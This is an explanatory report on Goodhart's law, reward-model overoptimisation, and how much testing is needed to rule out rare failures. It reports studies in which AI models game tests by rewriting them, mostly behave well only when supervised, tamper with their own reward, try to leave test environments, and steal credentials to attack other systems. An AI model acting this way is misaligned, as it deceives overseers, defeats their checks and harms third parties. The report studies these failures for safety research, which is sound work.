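Some people would exclude the regressional form from Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that any natural definition that includes it is very broad. Adversarial Goodhart is the hardest form to study in advance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) warns that the trends it measured may break down once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

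### Errors with light and heavy tails

Whether hard selection helps or harms depends largely on how often the proxy makes very large errors. Write the proxy as a sum:

proxy = goal + error

Suppose the goal and the error are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). On average they contribute equally to any given proxy score, so a candidate with proxy score m has an expected goal value of m/2. Selecting from more candidates keeps raising the winner's expected goal value, but only half as fast as its expected proxy score. The winner's expected goal value is 1.1 for the best of 10, 1.8 for the best of 100 and 2.3 for the best of 1,000.

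This kind of selection also makes bad outcomes rarer. Before selection, the goal falls below −2 for about 1 candidate in 44. Among candidates with a proxy score of 4, the goal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so it falls below −2 for about 1 in 130 million.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend this to errors that are correlated with the goal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected goal for a high proxy threshold m is approximately:

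m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives m/2. The sign depends only on a + c, the covariance between the goal and the proxy. So if the goal and the error are jointly normal, selecting harder on a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal keeps helping.

When a candidate's score is the sum of its true value (how well it meets the goal) and an error, and the error has a much heavier tail, an extremely high score is almost certainly due to the error. The top-scoring candidates then have huge errors. If those errors are independent of true value, the candidates' true value is no better than average.

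El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless. They call it strong when the correlation turns negative, so that further selection does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi instead classify cases by what happens to the goal, calling the law benign if the goal still rises to its maximum, weak if it stays below the maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum.

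The next table combines results from both papers. A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a fixed power of x, such as 1/x³.

| Goal | Error | Expected goal as selection becomes extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent of the goal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Levels off, near 1 if the error is small |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to its average before selection |
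| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail, independent | Keeps rising |
| Exponential | Power law, with larger errors for worse candidates | Falls to its minimum |
| No lower limit | Power law, with a heavier tail for worse candidates | Falls without limit |

In the last case, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. A developer who checked the average and spread of the proxy's error separately for good, mediocre and bad candidates would find nothing wrong.

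Lighter tails aren't always safer either. In the fifth case, Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. The result there depends on which candidates get the large errors, as well as how large the errors are.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also estimate how selective one can safely be. If the goal is bounded and the proxy's error follows a power law, selection can start to do harm when it keeps a smaller fraction of candidates than roughly √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. This threshold is about 48% for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures don't apply to all heavy-tailed errors. When they gave the goal a power-law distribution too, with a somewhat lighter tail than the error's, harm began only when selection kept around the top 1 in 4 million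 candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system that affects its users' tastes. The proxy underestimated how strongly people come to want what they have already been shown, but its correlation with the true goal was still 0.8. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. They don't consider this very simple simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it illustrates how an optimised system can change the conditions under which its proxy was accurate.

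### Why a penalty for drifting may not help

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the proxy is a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. To stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The training then maximises:

average proxy score − β × D

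Here β sets the strength of the penalty and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives output x with probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it with probability P(x), D is the sum over all outputs of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)). D is zero when the two models give every output with the same probability.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the proxy score is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the original model's scores have such a tail and a finite average, then for any target M and any allowance ε above zero, some trained model has an average score above M and a divergence below ε.

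The proof constructs such a model by choosing a very high score t and raising the chance of exceeding it to c/t, leaving the model otherwise almost unchanged. The average score rises by about c or more, because a fraction c/t of the outputs now score at least t. The divergence is about (c/t) × log(1/p), where p is the original chance of exceeding t. If the scores have a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

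For example, take c = 10 and compare a power-law tail, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, with an exponential tail, where that chance is e^(−x).

| Score t | New chance of exceeding it | Rise in average score | Divergence, power law | Divergence, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 or more | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 0.001% | 10 or more | 0.0003 | 10 |

Aiming for a more extreme score reduces the optimisation needed for the same gain by a factor of about 500 with the power law, but hardly changes it with the exponential.

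Kwa and colleagues also proved that if true quality is light-tailed, a model with a divergence near zero has almost the same average quality as the original. The proxy score can therefore rise without limit while quality doesn't improve. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation achieves nothing, which may not be a disaster.

But the first theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. If the harm done by the original model's outputs is heavy-tailed, another model can have an arbitrarily small divergence from the original and still do far more harm on average. In the second row of the table, the extreme output appears once in 100,000 runs, which is too rare for either the divergence or a test of ordinary size to reveal.

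These results prove that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that if β is fixed, the score and the divergence are more likely to both become very large, in which case quality may improve. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a fixed target, as some developers do. Once the average score is high, the model gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

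The positive result needs more assumptions. If the error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. Independence is essential. In one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples, quality is standard normal and the proxy is exact, except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where the proxy has a normal error with variance 4. Quality then tends to 1 as selection becomes extreme, since candidates near the top of that range need the smallest errors to win. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but with either value, quality does not rise without limit.

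Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models would score unusually highly. If 1% of answers had used the highest-scoring text they found, the average score would have risen by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35. They couldn't search all possible texts, so more extreme scores may exist. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had already found that optimising against a reward model can reduce true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that study were larger for bad answers, in which case light tails wouldn't have prevented the decline.

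### How accurate an objective must be

A perfect optimiser always chooses the option with the highest proxy score, so one sufficiently bad error can ruin the result. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) illustrates this with an agent that controls two railway switches. People rate three of the four settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. The agent's ratings are the same except that it rates the collision at 1, so a perfect optimiser using those ratings would choose the collision.

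Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, a proxy that disagrees with them about a single state can lead a perfect optimiser to the worst possible outcome. For example, a system of ten on/off switches has 1,024 states, so the proxy could be right about 99.9% of them and still lead to that outcome. If people rate some states as perfect, the proxy must be wrong about more than one state to have this effect. The theorem shows that such a proxy exists, but not how likely training is to produce one.

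*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses the broader question of how much a designer would have to tell an agent about human preferences to make it safe on average. In the paper's model, the designer gives the agent an objective that scores only outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and chooses the policy (its way of acting) that maximises the expected score.

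They define catastrophe using two reference points:

- contemporary value: the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designer's preferences, such as a network with random settings
- primordial value: the best average result when a fully informed agent optimises an objective that contains no information about the designer's preferences

Of the two values, contemporary value is expected to be far higher, and a catastrophe is performance below a safety threshold that lies between them. In this model, danger comes from competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over, and a coding agent that acted at random would struggle to get any change accepted, but a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

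The main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the objective must contain about the designer's preferences:

information ≥ (1/p) × d

Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in. Here p is the highest of these averages. The second factor, d, is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold and one that does so with a probability slightly above the primordial value. As safe outcomes become rarer, d grows. The first factor arises because the designer must fix the objective before anyone knows which outcomes are possible. The agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the objective has to rank a long list of safe alternatives above the dangerous ones.

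For example, if the safety threshold is 0.5, the second coin's probability is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be easy to supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion that a safe objective is impractical therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily hard to identify, which the theorem doesn't establish.

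The same authors later proposed a definition that doesn't refer to random policies, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). Baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, where players build cities from blocks, this could be a world of randomly chosen blocks. An agent's performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if:

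V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In a small worked example, the baseline is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has undone half of the difference. The definition distinguishes between a broken vase, the loss of everything people have built, and the still worse results of deliberate malice.

Both definitions use averages, so they can hide rare disasters, just as expected harm can. Suppose the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0, and an agent achieves 110 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 0 in the other. Its average is about 109.9, so its performance isn't catastrophic to any degree under either definition, even though one run in 1,000 loses all the value.

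### Do the assumptions hold?

The model assumes that random behaviour is relatively safe. In its simplest example, a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. If 90% of policies and 0.1% of outcomes are safe, acting at random is safe 90% of the time, while perfectly optimising an arbitrary objective is safe 0.1% of the time. This assumption is plausible for a robot that has to learn to stand up, but much less so for a system that already controls something dangerous, such as a car, which would crash if it steered at random. Contemporary value avoids this problem by using the best uninformed policy, which for a car might be to stay parked.

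The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, but a designer who objects to one blackout almost certainly objects to others. A second theorem assumes that the agent can generalise perfectly within known groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The authors argue that the required information would still be enormous, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar ones probably are too. A model that has learned a lot about human preferences from text may generalise in ways that neither theorem covers.

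No real system is a perfect optimiser. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that limited model size, finite data and imperfect training each stop a model from fully satisfying its objective. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a common training method can stall near mediocre outputs without reaching the proxy's maximum. An imperfect optimiser may therefore miss an exploit. If each candidate has a one-in-a-billion chance of containing an exploit, a system that chooses the best of 1,000 candidates will find one in about one query per million, whereas a perfect optimiser would use it every time.

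Imperfect training also has a drawback. Maier and colleagues argue that it creates a second gap, between the objective developers wrote down and the behaviour the model learned, in addition to the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that current systems, whose parameters are usually frozen after training, don't explicitly optimise an objective once deployed, but they leave open whether such systems might behave as if they did.

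### Ways to limit the damage

A strict limit on the proxy's errors would solve the problem. If the proxy is never wrong by more than B in either direction, the candidate with the highest proxy score is at most 2B worse than the best one, however many candidates there are. But the limit must hold for every output the optimiser could find, including those nobody has examined.

Limiting the proxy's range is much easier but doesn't have the same effect. In the railway example, every score lies between 0 and 1, and the agent still chooses the collision. A bounded score rules out the unlimited gains in the KL theorem, but it can cause other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no reason to avoid huge losses if its reward were capped.

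Limiting optimisation protects against errors that nobody has identified. Suppose an agent starts by choosing the railway collision 0.1% of the time and each of the other three settings 33.3% of the time. Optimisation then multiplies each setting's probability by e^(k × proxy score), where k measures the optimisation pressure, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Pressure (k) | Chance of a collision | Average value to people |
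|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 0.01 |

Moderate pressure improves the average, although collisions are already seven times as common at k = 10. Marklund and colleagues use the same kind of rule to prove what they call Goldilocks' law. Under this law, some combination of proxy and pressure beats contemporary value however little information the designer can supply, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The law provides no method for finding that combination. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation. The same uncertainty makes it hard to decide where to set that limit.

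Cross and colleagues favour quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction q of candidates instead of taking the best one, so no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If 0.1% of the original model's outputs are faulty and q is 10%, at most 1% of the selected outputs are faulty, even if the scorer ranks every faulty output at the top. The guarantee weakens over long tasks, because choosing this way at each of three steps could multiply the probability of a harmful sequence by up to 1,000. It also depends on the original model rarely doing harm, and quantilizers give up some of the benefit of finding exceptionally good outputs.

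Designers can also correct the objective as faults appear. Marklund and colleagues consider this promising because their theorem applies only when the designer sets the objective in advance. A designer who watches the agent, or whom the agent consults when it is unsure, needs to judge only the situations that arise. However, each correction may remove only part of the problem. Suppose the 0.1% exploit rate in the opening example comes from ten equally likely exploits. After the designer fixes nine of them, the best of 1,000 candidates is still faulty 9.5% of the time, and the best of 10,000 is faulty 63% of the time. Correction also comes too late if the first failure is irreversible.

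Finally, designers can reward actions instead of outcomes, for example by training a system to imitate what people do. The agent then gets no reward for an extreme strategy just because it leads to a high-scoring result. However, people must be able to recognise a good action, whereas an outcome-based objective could reward a cure for cancer without anyone knowing how to find one. A reviewer's judgement is also only a proxy for whether an action is good. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful but looking better to the reviewer than any harmless action, choosing the best-looking of 1,000 actions selects a harmful one 63% of the time.

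## What training experiments show about optimisation and failure

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a language model's answers change as developers optimise it harder against an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. As proxies, they used smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained to imitate the larger one.

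They optimised language models against each proxy by best-of-N selection and by reinforcement learning. The proxy score kept rising, while true quality rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fitted the change in true quality:

Best-of-N selection: change = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: change = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. A higher α means optimisation helps more at first, and a higher β means the proxy's errors cancel the benefit sooner. In best-of-N selection, true quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, quality peaks at about 1,400 candidates. Choosing from 10,000 loses 2% of the peak gain, and choosing from a million loses 19%.

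Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, led to higher peaks in true quality. A penalty for drifting from the original model didn't improve true quality at any given distance from it, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The curves show only average quality, so they don't show whether a model past the peak gives slightly worse answers to every query or terrible answers to a few.

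Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that researchers have since found similar overoptimisation in methods that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Many developers now also reward models for passing automatic checks, such as software tests. A model can sometimes pass such a check without doing the task. This is reward hacking, or scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose.

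### How rare cheating becomes routine

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that makes reward hacking easy to count. A model must use arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into a target number. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by rewriting the test or changing the target. The training reward depends only on the test, but the researchers can check the arithmetic separately.

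They first trained models to imitate solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept all 15,599 solutions that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) in which o4-mini had cheated. After this stage the models still almost never cheated. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate to 96% when the model always chose its most probable output and to 85% with random sampling.

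A simple calculation shows how training can amplify a rare behaviour this much. Suppose a model cheats in 1 in 1,000 attempts, and cheating always earns the reward while honest attempts earn it half the time. If each round of training reweights attempts in proportion to their reward, the odds of cheating double. The model cheats in about half its attempts after 10 rounds and in 99.9% after 20. But training can only strengthen a behaviour that the model sometimes tries, which may be why so few examples had such a large effect.

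When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. Only two of eight models that skipped the imitation stage learned to cheat. The outcome also depended on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after training on the contaminated examples.

The cheating spread to ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, where it mostly involved writing code that returned the answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These figures are less exact than those for the arithmetic task because another language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial.

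Çağatan and Zhao found that training can also settle on an exploit because the model never tries the intended strategy. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in AI Safety Gridworlds, small mazes with an observed reward used for training and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted.

In one maze, the agent earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. The 7B and 14B models learned to step back and forth over a single tile. Their observed reward reached about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0, out of a maximum of about 50. Both scores were close to the minimum before training, so the models were not already using the exploit.

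The researchers tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its own history and rewarding more varied output. None of these changes fixed the problem. The prompts only delayed the exploit, and a strong reward for variety made the output incoherent.

A second maze had a shortcut, and the agent was punished for using it only when a supervisor was present. The 14B model got an observed reward of about 40, roughly the maximum, and a hidden score of about 25. It must therefore have avoided most punishments while still using the shortcut, which suggests that it behaved well mainly when supervised. In its two successful runs, the 7B model scored lower on both measures, with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. Judged by the hidden score alone, the larger model looks clearly better.

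### Larger models and better rewards

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied model size and reward design together. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse dangerous ones. They then used a much larger model to check each answer for reward hacking.

The first reward scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and the third added a check for words describing the image.

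| Model size (parameters) | Form only | Plus answer keywords | Plus image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models and better reward design both reduced reward hacking, but the best combination still produced it in 11.9% of answers. With the first reward, most of the improvement came between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and going up to 32 billion made little difference. Checking for image keywords increased reward hacking at every size, because a model could pass the check by naming objects without using the picture properly.

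In a separate chart-reading test, evidence checks by a capable model reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of a check matters more than how much information it uses. That is plausible, but the two tests differed in their tasks as well as their checkers.

Reinforcement learning also made many answers worse, which the average didn't show. With the second reward, the largest model's answers improved by an average of 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, yet 26.4% of them were worse than before. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average hardly changed, and 41.7% of answers got worse. These results come from one family of models and rely on a model's judgement, but they show that developers need the distribution of changes as well as the mean.

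### Finding flaws and using them

Most of these experiments measure how often a model exploits a flaw that is easy to find. That rate may fall while the number of flaws a model can find rises. Suppose an older model can find 10 flaws in a system and exploits half of them, while a newer model can find 100 and exploits a tenth. The number of exploited flaws then rises from 5 to 10.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) mainly studied how willing models are to exploit a flaw. In one of their eight settings, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and could pass the check by inventing a summary. In another, it could reach a sales quota by recording an invalid sale. The researchers chose exploits that required little skill, and they acknowledge that such tests may miss more complex exploits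 by advanced models.

In each of four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the exploit rate rose by between 32% and 170% of its earlier value. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough through the harder tasks to cheat, so part of the rise reflects greater ability.

Telling the models not to use the specific exploit reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Developers can only give this instruction for exploits that someone has already identified.

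*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger difference between two related models. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after its initial training, cheated in 0.6% of tests. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. The models share their initial training but differ in everything that followed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

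Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding new ways to cheat. The median number of actions in a successful honest solution rose from 12 to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones. Those two increases are not statistically significant individually, but the pattern across all 13 models is unlikely to be due to chance. A model's exploit rate on easy tasks may therefore underestimate its rate on harder ones.

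Fixing the tests lowered the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed. The fixes removed opportunities to cheat, so the drop doesn't show that the models had become less inclined to do so.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* more directly separates a model's ability to find exploits from its tendency to use them. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of a set of new exploits when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in under 5%. A test of spontaneous cheating alone would have made Qwen look much less able to find exploits than it was.

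### How much harm an exploit does

The tendency to rewrite tests, harmless in an arithmetic game, can have serious consequences in an agent with wider access. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew were hackable. An environment is a task and the software that runs and scores it. They wanted to approximate what might have happened if Anthropic had not tried to prevent reward hacking.

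In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack.

Anthropic later ran the model through a simplified version of the Hugging Face incident. It reports that the model attacked in 38% of runs, with an interval of roughly 26% to 52%, while eight models without this special training never did. An interval that wide implies about 50 runs. If each of the other models also had about 50 runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 6%.

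The model behaved well in tests with no obvious grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found its misalignment very hard to detect with ordinary evaluations. Its worst behaviour depended on a particular kind of situation, so averaging over ordinary situations revealed little about that behaviour.

Reward hacking doesn't always spread in this way. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a case of reward hacking without egregious misalignment, and contrasts it with an earlier Anthropic experiment that produced sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The earlier experiment also trained the model on synthetic documents, which may partly explain the difference. How often a model cheats therefore doesn't reliably predict how much harm it would do to get a reward.

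### Anthropic's search of its own training

After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic looked for the origin of its models' biased reasoning. It used another model to flag episodes in which the model being trained recognised a constraint, argued its way around it and then broke it. The table gives the share of flagged episodes at three stages of reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
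|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Middle | 2.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Late | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

No model had a higher rate at the end than at the start. Anthropic found no single root cause and no obvious sign that training consistently rewarded biased reasoning. Each model trained on a different mix of tasks, so the columns are not directly comparable.

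Most of the flagged cases were also mild. In 42% of Mythos 5's flagged cases, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check what it had done. In a more serious form, which appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions because it thought the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which had no working solution.

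An overall rate can stay almost flat while something much rarer becomes more common. If a severe form of biased reasoning went from one episode in a million to one in 10,000, a total of 2.5% would rise only to about 2.51%. Anthropic tracked one rarer form separately. In the computer-use tasks where Mythos 5 made excuses about simulation, the frequency of those excuses fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. But the search could find only reasoning that the model had written down and the classifiers recognised.

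Anthropic also tested a possible remedy. Its alignment environments include tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where the model is rewarded only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further with more of these environments. They then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

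| Version of Mythos 5 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Final model | 4.1 |
| Copy with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

This is better evidence than a comparison between model generations, because both later versions came from the same starting point. However, each version was trained only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Reward hacking has proved difficult to prevent at its source. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after signs of reward hacking. In April it froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

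In August 2026, Qi and colleagues wrote that reward hacking is "only likely to get harder" to remove as models get smarter. Anthropic's September assessment repeats this forecast, citing the company's August post. The forecast is based on experience rather than a measured trend. It mainly concerns how many flaws models can find, so it could hold even if models exploit known flaws less often.

### Rates across model generations

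Newer models have done better on some measures. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's later test of biased reasoning, most older models had average scores between about 4.5 and 6, while the averages for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were lower, at 1.7 and 1.6.

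Results from Anthropic's simulations of the 2026 incidents are less consistent. The next table extends the earlier results to eight models and shows the share of runs in which each behaviour occurred.

| Model | Severe harm in hacking exercise | Attempt to leave test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
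| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its test environment, whereas Opus 4.6 tried to in more than half its runs. But Mythos 5.1 did severe harm in the hacking exercise more often than Opus 4.6. The exact ranking is uncertain, but a lower failure rate on one measure clearly doesn't guarantee a lower rate on another.

Falling averages are reassuring if mild and severe exploits have the same cause. In the experiment with 80 hackable environments, the same training produced both ordinary cheating and simulated cyberattacks, which supports this possibility. If they do share a cause, removing those environments might reduce both.

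If mild and severe exploits have different causes, the overall exploit rate and the expected harm can move in opposite directions. Suppose mild exploits occur in 10% of runs and cost $1 each, while severe ones occur in 1 run out of 100,000 and cost $1 million. If training makes mild exploits ten times rarer but severe ones twice as common, the overall exploit rate falls from about 10% to 1%, but expected harm rises from $10.10 to $20.01 per run. A test of 1,000 runs would clearly show the lower exploit rate but would almost certainly contain no severe exploits.

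Mythos 5 is an example of a serious problem that average scores did not reveal. Anthropic trained one version with early alignment environments and another without them. In its evaluations at the time, the second version was slightly worse, but comparable to Mythos Preview and within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company built the simulation that exposed the problem only after the incidents, and it now believes that removing the alignment environments was a mistake.

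## How much testing it takes to show that a failure is rare

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on how common failures can be, and this limit falls as the test gets longer. A short calculation gives the length of failure-free testing needed to support a given claim about the failure rate. For the lowest failure rates that engineers require, the test would often be too long to run in practice.

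### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. It passes them all with probability (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the rate were any higher, n trials would include at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

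| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials for 50% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in a million | 700,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 700 million | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

To be likely to pass such a test, a system must fail much less often than the target rate. A system that just meets a target of one failure in a million trials has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 28 million trials. Testers can reduce this margin by deciding in advance to tolerate one failure. The test then needs 4.7 million trials, but a system that fails once in 9 million has a 90% chance of passing.

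The rule uses only the number of trials and the fact that none failed. Forecasts based on elicitation probabilities can estimate lower failure rates with fewer queries, but they assume a shape for the tail of the distribution of those probabilities.

### Targets that testing can't reach

Civil aviation requires some systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this requirement reasonable. Even at that rate, one such system would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

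The 10% figure implies that the whole fleet flies about 100 million hours in its lifetime. Even if no aircraft ever had such a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 failures per 100 million hours, which is 30 times the target.

Testing before release is harder still. A system that fails once in a billion hours would take about 114,000 years on average to fail once, or 11 years if 10,000 copies ran at once. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this takes three times as long, or 34 years with 10,000 copies. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) thought that such systems would usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

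Fixing faults as they appear doesn't make the amount of testing practical. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, took six programs from an earlier experiment and extended the trend in their failure rates as programmers removed bugs. In one program, the rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% over six bugs. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach that target would take 340,000 years of testing for that program. Estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

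Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause failures most often usually show up first. In tests of a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

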